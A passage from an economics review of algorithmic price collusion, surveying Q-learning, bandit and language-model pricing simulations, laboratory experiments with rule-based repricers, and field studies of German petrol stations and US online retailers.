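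Hartline's test does not work well in the first model, though. In his review, he treats a seller that leads with a high price as non-competitive and a follower that makes its best reply as competitive, so the slow firm would be the one at fault. But if its rival reacts instantly, the slow firm always sells the same amount at a given price, and an ordinary learner that experimented with its own price would settle on 1.50 without knowing that it had a rival. Both firms would then be doing what a good algorithm does, and both prices would still be above the competitive level.

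Calling the result collusion doesn't change what customers pay, but it affects who might be liable. American price-fixing law applies to agreements between competitors. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that the law can reach algorithms that collude without an express agreement, but a case with only one guilty party needs a different legal basis. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought such a case against Amazon, which it accuses of manipulating other shops' pricing algorithms into raising prices. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that the claim relies on a power to act against unfair competition that other antitrust statutes do not cover. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that a focus on collusion is too narrow, since a single firm with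 a superior algorithm can start the harm.

The choice also affects which algorithms a regulator would forbid. A ban on threats would stop the coercive rule but not the coin. Hartline would allow only learners without swap regret, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. This would rule out the coin, but also a seller who posts a high price and never thinks about it again. Hartline accepts this because a regulator may be unable to tell such a seller from one who is manipulating the market. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, told the magazine that one way to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal.

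## Simulations with learning algorithms and language models

The standard repeated game has many equilibria, and the folk theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than another. To find out what prices firms would reach using software that learns from experience, economists simulate a market in which two or more algorithms set prices for many rounds, and record where the prices settle.

### Two equilibria from a complete list

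Eschenbaum and Meylahn have a complete list of the Nash equilibria of their three-price duopoly, so it shows what a learning process has to choose from. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.47, the monopoly price is 1.92 and the middle price is 1.70. A firm that charges p while its rival charges q sells to a share

e^(4(2 − p)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − q)))

of customers. This gives the following profits per 100 customers.

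| Own price | Rival at 1.92 | Rival at 1.70 | Rival at 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.92** | 33.7 | 22.0 | 11.8 |
| **1.70** | 41.0 | 30.4 | 18.5 |
| **1.47** | 36.8 | 31.0 | 22.3 |

Each firm remembers only the last round, so its strategy consists of nine prices, one for each pair of prices the firms could have charged in that round. The two firms use the same strategy in 29 of the 101 equilibria.

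In one of these, both firms charge 1.47 after all nine pairs. In another, both charge 1.92 if they both charged 1.92 or both charged 1.47 in the previous round, and 1.47 after any of the other seven pairs. A firm that undercuts to 1.70 then gains about 7 in that round. In the next round both firms charge 1.47, which costs it about 11, and then both return to 1.92. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable if δ is at least about 0.63. In the two-price game, one round of punishment was never enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

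At δ = 0.95, both the competitive strategy and the reward-and-punishment strategy are equilibria. The way two algorithms learn determines which equilibrium they reach.

### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that computer scientists developed for decisions with delayed consequences. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each state (here, the last round's prices) and a column for each price it can charge. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and making the best choices afterwards.

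1. It finds the row for the current state.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row. With some probability, which falls over time, it picks a price at random instead.
3. It observes its profit and the new state.
4. It updates the one entry it has just used, according to the formula

new entry = (1 − a) × old entry + a × (profit + δ × highest entry in the new row),

where a is the learning rate.

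Take the two-price game with δ = 0.95 and a = 0.15. Earning 1 in every round is then worth 20 in total. Suppose both firms have just charged p_C, and A's entries for that state are 20 for p_C and 20.5 for p_M. A charges p_M, B charges p_C, and A earns 0. If the highest entry in the new row is 20, the entry for p_M falls to

0.85 × 20.5 + 0.15 × (0 + 0.95 × 20) = 20.275.

After two more such rounds it is below 20, and A's algorithm switches to p_C in that state.

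If B always charges p_C, the correct entries in A's table are 20 for p_C and 19 for p_M in every row. Two algorithms with these tables will charge p_C forever once they stop experimenting. The competitive equilibrium of the standard game therefore remains an equilibrium under Q-learning. Simulations can show that algorithms rarely reach it from a particular starting point, but they can't prove that the competitive outcome is impossible, even if many runs end at high prices.

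A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will find the best strategy if it experiments enough. Two Q-learners have no such general guarantee, because each one's environment changes as the other learns. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point to a variant, decentralized Q-learning, that has been proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium in any game where firms that revise their strategies one at a time can always reach an equilibrium through a series of best replies. The proof covers low-price equilibria as well as high-price ones.

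### Q-learners that punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues used the same demand and costs with a list of 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The firms set prices simultaneously and remembered the last round, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then experimented less and less. A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation.

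The outcome measure is the profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In the case examined most closely it was 85%, although both firms settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settled on two different prices, and in the rest prices kept cycling.

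To see what held prices up, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round and then let both continue as they had learned. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The algorithm forced to cut its price lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

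This is a gentler version of the reward-and-punishment strategy in the three-price game. Grim trigger never appeared. While the algorithms were still experimenting, one of them would sooner or later have triggered it by accident, and both would have stayed at low prices until further experiments led them away from those prices. In 92% of sessions, the final strategies led back to the same long-run prices from all 225 states.

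The average profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and to 56% with four. It also fell to 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, and to 70% when demand varied strongly at random.

The main practical objection is how long this takes. With moderate experimentation, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues note that prices begin to rise much earlier. Firms could also train their algorithms in a simulated market first, but an algorithm trained this way adapts to its training partner. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired Q-learners that had trained with different partners, collusion broke down and prices became competitive.

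### High prices by mistake

An algorithm may also charge a high price because it hasn't learned that a lower one would earn more. Suppose two algorithms in the two-price game have no memory of past prices, and each records only the average profit it has earned at p_M and at p_C. If they happen to switch prices at the same moments, each records an average of 2 at p_M and 1 at p_C, so both settle at p_M. Neither ever undercuts alone, so neither records the 3 it would earn by doing so.

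*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) tested how much this matters. In its simulated market, two firms sell identical goods that cost 2 to make, and customers buy one unit per round at any price up to 10, which is the monopoly price. The firms choose from 100 prices. As in the earlier example with identical goods, a single round has two equilibria close to cost, at 2.03 and 2.13. The firms' algorithms have no memory and give no weight to future profits, so they cannot punish a price cut or be deterred by the threat of punishment.

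When the algorithms learned only from the prices they charged, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When they also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, all 100 runs ended at 2.13 after about 105 rounds.

The difference comes from how each algorithm treats prices it has abandoned. Every estimate starts above the highest possible profit, so at first each price earns less than estimated and the algorithm tries another. A price gets a low estimate if the rival happened to charge less whenever the algorithm tried it. Eventually both firms charge the same price and stop searching, because the profit from sharing the market exceeds their estimates for all the other prices. At 8.34 each firm earns about 3.17 per round, but it could earn almost twice as much by cutting its price by one step.

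Asker and colleagues also prove a general result for algorithms that ignore the future. If the algorithms update their profit estimates for every price, including prices they did not charge, they can settle only at a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Once they settle, each estimate approaches the price's true profit against the rival's price, so an algorithm would eventually switch if another price earned more. If the algorithms update estimates only for the prices they charge, they can settle at any price on the list, depending on their initial estimates.

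The competitive result no longer holds when algorithms have a memory of the last round's prices and give weight to future profits. The next table compares final prices with and without these features. The simulations with memory use a shorter list of 25 prices, and the highest competitive price on that list is 2.51.

| What the algorithm learns from | No memory, no weight on the future | Memory, δ = 0.95 |
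|---|---|---|
| **Only the price it charged** | Median 8.34 | Median 10.00 |
| **That price, plus the rule that higher prices don't sell more** | Between 2.03 and 3.84 | Median 7.50 |
| **Every price** | All at 2.13 | Median 6.25 |

An algorithm with memory can calculate what a price it didn't charge would have earned in the current round, but it can't directly observe how the rival would have responded later. Its estimate of that response may be wrong and never get corrected. If it wrongly estimates that the rival would punish a price cut, that error can keep the price high, just as a real threat would.

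High prices were less common with more competitors. When the algorithms had no memory and learned only from the price they charged, prices ended above the competitive level in every run with two firms, in 72% of runs with three and in 20% with four. Random experiments did less to lower prices. Even when two algorithms still chose at random 40% of the time after 10,000 rounds, the median final price was 4.15.

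A firm choosing between these designs has little reason to prefer the one that learns from every price. In the version without memory, two firms earn far more if both use the design that learns only from its own price. Every other combination leads to competitive prices. As with price-matching guarantees, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to make the competitive choice, here the design that learns from every price, but that choice is weakly dominated.

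### Telling strategy from error

Calvano and colleagues were aware of this problem. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had earlier simulated Q-learners that chose quantities. Output was lowest when the algorithms had no memory and ignored the future, a result that punishment can't explain.

They therefore checked whether their own algorithms were making mistakes. They froze one algorithm's final strategy and calculated the best reply to it. In about half the sessions, both algorithms were playing best replies along the path that prices followed. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2%. The strategies were less consistent after rare departures from this path, and they almost never formed a subgame perfect equilibrium.

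The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. When δ was 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could arise because the price list omits the exact competitive price. Algorithms without memory did only slightly better. The gain rose a little at even lower values of δ, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

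By these tests, the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market are mostly strategic, while those in Asker and colleagues' market without memory are mistakes. High prices aren't necessarily strategic when algorithms have memory, either. When Asker and colleagues gave their algorithms memory but still no concern for the future, the median price was 8.75, so most of the increase above the competitive price didn't depend on punishment.

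### Algorithms that usually reach the competitive price

Q-learning is slow, and nobody has shown that firms commonly use it for pricing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* studies bandit algorithms, which learn much faster because they don't keep track of states. They choose each price using only the profits earned from the prices they charged before.

The paper proves a result for "mean-based" algorithms, a class that includes some no-regret learners. Such an algorithm almost never charges a price if another would clearly have earned more on average so far. In the two-price game, p_C is dominant and earns 1 more than p_M in every round, so each firm's algorithm eventually almost stops charging p_M. With longer price lists, the argument repeats, because other prices become clearly worse once the algorithms have dropped the worst ones. If all firms are alike and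 demand is either linear or goes entirely to the cheapest seller, this leaves only prices at or next to the competitive equilibrium.

The paper also simulates four widely used bandit algorithms, most of which the proof does not cover, in five markets with 21 prices each. Prices stayed well above the competitive level only when every seller used upper confidence bound, or UCB. This algorithm scores each price by its average profit plus a bonus that is larger the less often the price has been tried, and charges the price with the highest score. Even when every seller used UCB, the results varied widely between runs, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When UCB faced a different algorithm, prices were close to competitive.

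Two copies of UCB tend to try the same prices at the same time, much like the two algorithms that compared 2 with 1. Random experiments break this pattern. The paper cites a 2024 study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma by Douglas and colleagues, in which UCB always learned to cooperate, while an algorithm that experimented at random never did. Whether algorithms leave mutual low pricing can therefore depend on how they experiment, which has nothing to do with rewards or punishments.

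The evidence on how experimentation affects Q-learners is mixed. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits tended to be highest when the algorithms experimented extensively, but the bandit paper cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude.

### Language models that set prices

A large language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each copy received the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of the demand formula or of cooperating with its rival.

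The simulations used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated the goal of long-run profit, and the second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive price of 1.47 with both versions. They averaged 1.69 with the second version and were significantly higher with the first, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price of 1.92. Profits with the first version were close to the monopoly level.

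To find out why, Fish and colleagues replaced the model's notes in the middle of a run. Notes about avoiding a price war raised its next price by 0.039 on average, and notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are about 5% of the monopoly markup, so the written reasoning had a real but small effect on prices.

The evidence for punishment is weaker for the language models than for the Q-learners. With the instructions that led to higher prices, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 in the next round, and the effect then faded. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts its price permanently to 1.65. If the other responds at this estimated rate, its price falls by only about 0.03, and the firm that cut its price earns about 7% more per round than before, so a punishment this mild would not deter undercutting. The models might respond more strongly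 to large cuts than to the ordinary price changes behind this estimate, but they might also have been missing an opportunity to profit by undercutting.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. This more capable model still priced above the competitive level, with an average price of 1.79 and an average profit gain of about 43%.

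Real competitors may use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four firms, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all inexpensive and set to use as little reasoning as possible. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds.

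| Models used by the four firms | Price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 1.91 | 79% |
| **Four Gemini** | 2.29 | 72% |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 24% |
| **Four GPT** | 2.62 | −15% |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 2.08 | 92% |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 1.56 | 33% |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 2% |

In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that the firms lost many of their customers, so the negative figure for GPT does not mean that its prices were competitive. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, which every Gemini firm charged in the first round, and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

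Mixing models had no consistent effect. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model did much worse than the average single-model market (p = 0.017), but the difference is not significant after correcting for Lee's seven comparisons (p = 0.117).

Here too, punishment explains little of what happened after prices settled. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to 18%. A firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took more customers.

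Firms might also let software improve the instructions. In Tian (2026), *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, two language models set prices in several simulated markets, and another language model, the optimiser, then read the results and rewrote their shared instructions. After three rewrites, prices were steadier and each firm's profit was closer to the monopoly level than at the start (p = 0.03), but the firms' total profit did not change significantly. The new instructions, which recommended keeping a stable gap between the two prices and avoiding ties, also worked in markets the optimiser had not seen. Because the optimiser read both firms' records and gave them the same advice, the experiment is more like two competitors hiring the same consultant than two firms improving their pricing independently.

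## Laboratory experiments with people who choose pricing rules

Many online sellers use a repricer, a tool that applies a few if-then rules picked by the seller, instead of training a learning algorithm or asking a language model for a price. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, built a similar tool for an online experiment. Their data cover 966 people in 483 pairs and include every rule these people wrote.

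### A dashboard with 67,068 rules

The two people in each pair played rival sellers of the same product. One customer arrived in each of 50 periods and bought from the cheaper seller. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, production cost nothing, and each seller was equally likely to make the sale if the prices were equal. Each seller earned an average of 5 per period if both charged the monopoly price of 10, and 1 if both charged the competitive price of 2.

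Each participant used a dashboard to choose a starting price, an instruction for periods after making a sale, and another for periods after losing one. An instruction could keep the current price, set a fixed price, or set a price relative to the rival's last price or the seller's own. The rules then updated the two sellers' prices in alternation, and participants could not change them during the 50 periods. Afterwards both participants saw the full price record and could write new rules for the next game. They played five games, always against the same rival.

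The researchers worked out that the dashboard allows 67,068 rules that behave differently, and calculated the expected profits for every possible pair of them.

| Lasting prices | Pairs of rules in equilibrium | Profit of each seller per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both always charge 2 | 156,025 | 1 |
| Both charge the same price, from 3 to 10 | 627 | 1.5 to 5 |
| Prices cycle | 20 | 1.95 and 3.17, or 2.2 and 2.7 |

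Every price from 2 to 10 can therefore last in equilibrium, as one would expect from the theory of firms that choose their rules once. Over 99% of the equilibrium pairs are competitive, but that doesn't make the competitive price the most likely outcome, because the 395 rules that produce it all set a price of 2 whatever the rival does and differ only in instructions that are never used.

The higher prices depend on rules that keep the current price after a sale and match the rival's price after losing one. Suppose sellers A and B both use such a rule and start at 10. If A starts at 9, it wins the first sale and perhaps the second. B then matches 9, and the price stays there because a seller that raised its price would lose the sale and have to match its rival. A's expected total over 50 periods falls from 250 to about 232. Undercutting near the end would be profitable, but a rule on this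 dashboard can't depend on the period.

It is almost an equilibrium for both sellers to use plain tit-for-tat, which matches the rival's price after a sale too. One seller can gain about 0.5% by instead starting at 9 and then always charging 10. The next table shows A's expected total over 50 periods if each seller chooses between tit-for-tat starting at 10 and always charging 2.

| A's rule | B: tit-for-tat from 10 | B: always 2 |
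|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat from 10** | 250 | 48.5 |
| **Always 2** | 51.5 | 50 |

Both sellers always charging 2 is an equilibrium, but only by a small margin. Seller A loses 1.5 points if it offers tit-for-tat and its rival stays at 2, but gains almost 200 if the rival makes the same offer. In this two-rule comparison, A should make the offer if it thinks there is at least a 1% chance that B will too.

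### What people chose

The experiment had six versions, which differed only in the help participants received. All 67,068 rules were available in every version. Each price in the table is the lower of the two prices, averaged over all five games. The last column includes rules that match the rival's price only after losing a sale.

| Help on the dashboard | Pairs | Average price | Tit-for-tat rules |
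|---|---|---|---|
| **None (baseline)** | 88 | 3.43 | 8.1% |
| **Neutral chatbot** | 71 | 3.52 | 6.5% |
| **Warning about price wars** | 82 | 4.13 | 12.4% |
| **Warning and a chatbot that repeated it** | 78 | 4.15 | 6.5% |
| **Warning and a menu of three rules** | 82 | 4.26 | 23.3% |
| **Warning and one-click tit-for-tat from 10** | 82 | 5.28 | 40.0% |

Without any help, people kept prices above the competitive level of 2, but less than a fifth of the way from 2 to 10. About a third of their rules undercut the rival or kept lowering their own price. Few of these markets seem to have been close to an equilibrium. In the first game of the version with a neutral chatbot, participants who hadn't used it earned only about half of what the best reply to their rival's rule would have earned. Mistakes may therefore be part of the reason prices were above 2, as in some of the simulations with learning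 algorithms.

The warning raised prices by 0.70 (p = 0.002). It gave participants specific advice, similar to what commercial repricing firms publish, to start near the maximum price, raise their price after a sale and match the rival's price after losing a sale. It also mentioned that the rival had the same information. The share of undercutting rules fell from 35% to 25%, while the share of rules that became more accommodating after a sale rose from 21% to 31%.

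The one-click option raised prices more than the warning alone did (p = 0.001), although most participants still built a different rule. If 40% of people choose tit-for-tat independently, both sellers in a pair will have it only 16% of the time. This may help explain why the average price was no higher than 5.28. Prices in this version also fell by about 1 over the 50 periods.

The menu offered tit-for-tat, an undercutting rule and a cycling rule that undercuts down to 2 and then returns to 10. Cycling rules made up 30% of choices with the menu but were rare elsewhere, so people seldom think of cycling unless someone suggests it. Average prices were not significantly higher than with the warning alone (p = 0.16).

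Access to the neutral chatbot had no significant effect on prices (p = 0.33), although 74% of participants sent it at least one message. Giving participants a chatbot that promoted high prices, in addition to the warning, made no significant difference either (p = 0.54).

Starting prices explain much of the variation. Among pairs in which the lower of the two starting prices was the same, the versions no longer differed significantly. A high starting price was most effective when neither rule was quick to cut its price.

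Some of the effect also came from both sellers having seen the same advice. Hillenbrand and colleagues matched each rule from the first game with every rule from the baseline. Rules written with the one-click option raised the average price by 0.63, and those written with the warning alone by 0.33. These increases are smaller than in the original pairs, but they show that advising one seller can raise prices even if its rival received no advice.

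Average prices showed no clear trend over the five games in any version. People in the baseline could revise their pricing rules four times against the same rival, but their prices still did not get close to the monopoly price.

### Language models at the same dashboard

The researchers also gave the baseline task to language models, with instructions to maximise their own average profit. They used Llama 3.3, as well as Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, each with and without extended reasoning. For each of the five configurations, 50 pairs of identical models played five games, revising their rules between games as people did.

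Llama set lower prices than people in the baseline, while the more advanced models set significantly higher ones. GLM-5 with reasoning had the highest prices of any group, human or machine. Most models settled on rules like tit-for-tat with high starting prices, especially when reasoning was on. The chatbots in the human experiment also ran on Llama, which may be one reason the neutral advice didn't raise prices.

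Fish and colleagues found that language models hardly reacted to a rival's price cut when they set every price themselves. A model that instead writes a tit-for-tat rule is committed to matching any cut in full, so a rival profits much less from undercutting it.

Pairs of identical models have an advantage, because they tend to reason in the same way and choose similar starting prices. The experiment therefore also included 75 pairs that covered every combination of the five configurations. Their average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the human baseline. In the 15 pairs where both models used extended reasoning, the average was 5.20, about the same as with the one-click option. But only five of those 15 pairs combined Qwen with GLM, so this is weak evidence about rival sellers that use different models.

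### Taking turns and replying quickly

The dashboard experiment combined turn-taking with rules that stayed fixed for 50 periods, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Leufkens and Peeters (2008), in *Price dynamics and collusion under short-run price commitments*, tested turn-taking alone. Their 118 students chose each price by hand from the seven in Maskin and Tirole's example, where the monopoly price of 3 yields a joint profit of 9. Half the pairs took turns and the others set prices simultaneously. Some games had a 2% chance of ending after each round and lasted 67 rounds, while others had a known end after 80.

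| Ending | Moves | Joint profit per round | Pairs that settled at 3 | Pairs with price cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | Simultaneous | 7.38 | 7 of 14 | 4 |
| **Random** | Alternating | 8.44 | 13 of 15 | 1 |
| **Known** | Simultaneous | 8.18 | 12 of 15 | 0 |
| **Known** | Alternating | 7.87 | 9 of 15 | 5 |

When the game ended at random, taking turns raised joint profit significantly (p = 0.03). Maskin and Tirole's theory allows either a stable monopoly price or price cycles in this case, and people nearly always reached the stable price. When the ending was known, taking turns made no significant difference to profits. In that case, backward induction predicts a repeating price cycle for firms that take turns, and a third of those pairs did cycle.

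Only three of the 59 pairs settled at a price of 1, the higher of the two competitive prices in a single round, and all three set prices simultaneously. This fits the idea that low prices are harder to sustain when firms take turns, but three pairs are too few to rule out chance. The alternating sessions also took place ten months before the simultaneous ones, so the researchers didn't assign students to the two timings at random.

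When moves were simultaneous and the end was known, 12 of the 15 pairs settled at a price of 3. Leufkens and Peeters predict only 0 or 1 in this case, which is too narrow. As in the earlier four-round example, the threat of finishing at the lower competitive price can sustain a high price until shortly before the end. Here a firm gains 3.5 by undercutting, but each firm loses 5 if the final two rounds are played at 0 instead of 1. The high prices therefore don't show that people ignored the end of the game.

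Speed had a much larger effect in *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012). Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, earning money continuously, and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Participants changed partners after each period and played 32 to 36 periods in a session. In most of the games, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When participants could switch only at the start of each of eight subperiods, cooperation was less than half as common, and with a single choice per period it was close to zero.

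In follow-up sessions, cooperation increased almost linearly as the subperiods became shorter, and with one-second subperiods it came close to the continuous level. Players were not bound to a rule, but a quick reply was enough to make undercutting unattractive. With one-second subperiods, a player who defects can profit for only a sixtieth of the game if the partner responds in the next subperiod. All these games had a known end, so the usual reasoning backwards from the last subperiod predicts no cooperation. Players still cooperated unless the subperiods were long.

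### Rules that are costly to change

If people can reply quickly, it is less clear what binding them to a rule adds. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, had students write sets of if-then rules for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 98% chance of another round. Everybody could rewrite their rules for free before each of up to ten games. During a game, one group could still revise for free, while the other had to pay 250 points per revision. The analysis covers the 74 students who answered every question correctly on a quiz about the software.

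| Share of choices that were cooperative | Revision free | Revision costs 250 |
|---|---|---|
| **Games 1 to 5** | 36% | 23% |
| **Games 6 to 10** | 57% | 27% |

The fee for revising a rule was high, but a revision that led from defection to cooperation would have recovered it in about 20 rounds, because each player earned 38 points per round when both cooperated and 25 when both defected. Even so, students who had to pay revised only 0.18 times per game, compared with 2.37 times when revision was free. The share of students with a rule that continued mutual cooperation grew from 39% to 66% when revision was free, but only from 44% to 50% when there was a fee.

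This result doesn't refute Salcedo's theorem about rarely revised rules, because the theorem assumes that a firm can read its rival's rule when it revises its own. The students saw each other's choices but not each other's rules, and when the fee bound one of them, it bound the other too. Their situation was closer to a single simultaneous choice of rules, where low prices remain an equilibrium. The experiment is still evidence against the simpler idea that commitment alone makes people cooperate.

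Because revising a rule was free, people could also experiment and learn during a game. Romero and Rosokha mention a related experiment in which letting people revise a rule at a small cost raised cooperation in a game like price competition, but not in one like competition in quantities.

Learning can take much longer than most experiments allow. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had people choose quantities in 1,200 periods of four seconds each, whereas earlier studies had usually stopped after about 50 periods. Behaviour was competitive at first, but duopolies later came close to the output that maximises joint profit. The flat prices over five games on the dashboard may therefore be a poor guide to what sellers would do after years of revising their rules.

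### The revision model remains untested

These experiments suggest that people leave the competitive price more often when they can reply quickly and when they can revise their rules. They don't show that binding rules help when the rival can't read them. None of the experiments tests the combination that Salcedo's theorem and Lamba and Zhuk's model depend on, in which one firm's rule stays in force while the other firm reads it and revises its own.

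On the dashboard, both participants revised at the same time and saw only past prices. Suppose both charged 2 throughout one game, and A then switched to tit-for-tat starting at 2. The next price record would show another 50 periods at 2, so B could discover the switch only by raising its own price in a later game. If B chose a fixed price of 10, it would lose 1 or 2 points before A matched its price, and then earn 5 per period instead of 1. But if A was still using the always-low rule, B would sell nothing for 50 periods. B had no way to run the brief price tests that Lamba and Zhuk's model allows.

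Other experiments in which people choose whole strategies also hide the rival's choice. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), people chose one of ten strategies for each of 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas without being told which one their opponent had chosen.

Researchers could test Lamba and Zhuk's model directly by starting both participants on always low, letting them revise their rules at random and separate times, and showing each the other's current rule. The model predicts that both prices will reach p_M once each participant has had a chance to revise. Hiding the rules in half of the sessions would also show how much the result depends on participants being able to read them.

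## Evidence from real markets, and what the law can reach

No field study has tested the revision model either. Economists can follow prices hour by hour, but they usually have to infer the pricing rules from how the prices move. The most detailed evidence comes from online retailers, German petrol stations and merchants on Amazon.

### Five retailers at three speeds

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from April 2018 to October 2019. Their data cover the five largest American online retailers in that category: Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They identify the retailers only by letter in their results.

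| Retailer | When it can change prices | Products with a price change on an average day | Price of the same product compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Any hour | 37% | |
| **B** | Any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| **C** | Once a day | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| **D** | Once a week | 2% | 28% higher |
| **E** | Once a week | 2.4% | 33% higher |

To find out whether the fast retailers follow the slow ones, Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but didn't. In the three days after a change by D, A changed its price for that product 0.77 more times than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. B made 0.32 more changes, an increase of 34%. These extra changes came after D's, whereas the fast retailers would probably have moved first if a shock to costs or demand had caused all these changes.

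The response took about 48 to 72 hours, which is slow for software that can change a price at any hour. With that delay, α, the share of the week left after the faster firm has reacted, is still between about 0.57 and 0.71, which is large enough for Brown and MacKay's model to predict noticeably higher prices.

The price differences also fit the model, in which the faster firm charges less. But there are only five retailers, and nobody assigned their software at random. A pharmacy chain, for example, might have both slow software and customers who don't compare prices much. Brown and MacKay estimate that the differences in technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures depend on the model being right, because they come from fitting it to the data and recalculating prices as if all five firms set them simultaneously.

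More direct evidence comes from a legal settlement that left one petrol retailer unable to quickly observe and respond to its rivals' price changes. Byrne and colleagues studied the settlement's effects in 2025 and found, as Brown and MacKay report, that differences in pricing frequency raise prices.

### Petrol stations with new software

German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013, and machine-learning pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened when stations adopted the software.

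No public record shows which stations did, so the researchers tracked how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins, such as having a better manager. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for its stations, but its decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. This method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as the brand's general pricing policy.

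Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, which implies an increase from roughly 8.4 to 11.6 cents.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe a later version of the study in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version uses four measures and identifies only about 20% of stations as adopters. Its estimate of the average increase in margins is larger, at 15% instead of 9%, but the increase where every station adopts is still almost 40%. The published version, by Assad and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern in markets with two and three stations. The main result therefore doesn't depend on one way of identifying adopters.

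The German result, however, fits poorly with the idea that one fast firm is enough to raise prices. Brown and MacKay suggest that it could come from collusion or from both stations committing to rules.

The 2021 version also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the algorithms were learning not to undercut each other. Randomly timed revisions would instead make average margins rise gradually from the start. In Lamba and Zhuk's two-price model, firms that start with always low reach p_M once both have had a chance to revise. If this takes a year on average, each firm revises about every eight months, and more than a quarter of pairs are already at p_M after six months. A flat year followed by a rise looks more like slow learning, or like an update that a software supplier sent to all its customers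 at once.

Once both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to an increase. This resembles a price-matching guarantee more than tit-for-tat, which also copies increases. The two-price proof depends on increases being copied. However, the stations may already have been following increases before they adopted the software, in which case the adoption data would not show it.

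The two stations may not have chosen their rules separately. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. The study could not observe which software each station used, so Clark and Ershov call for a census.

### Price resets on Amazon

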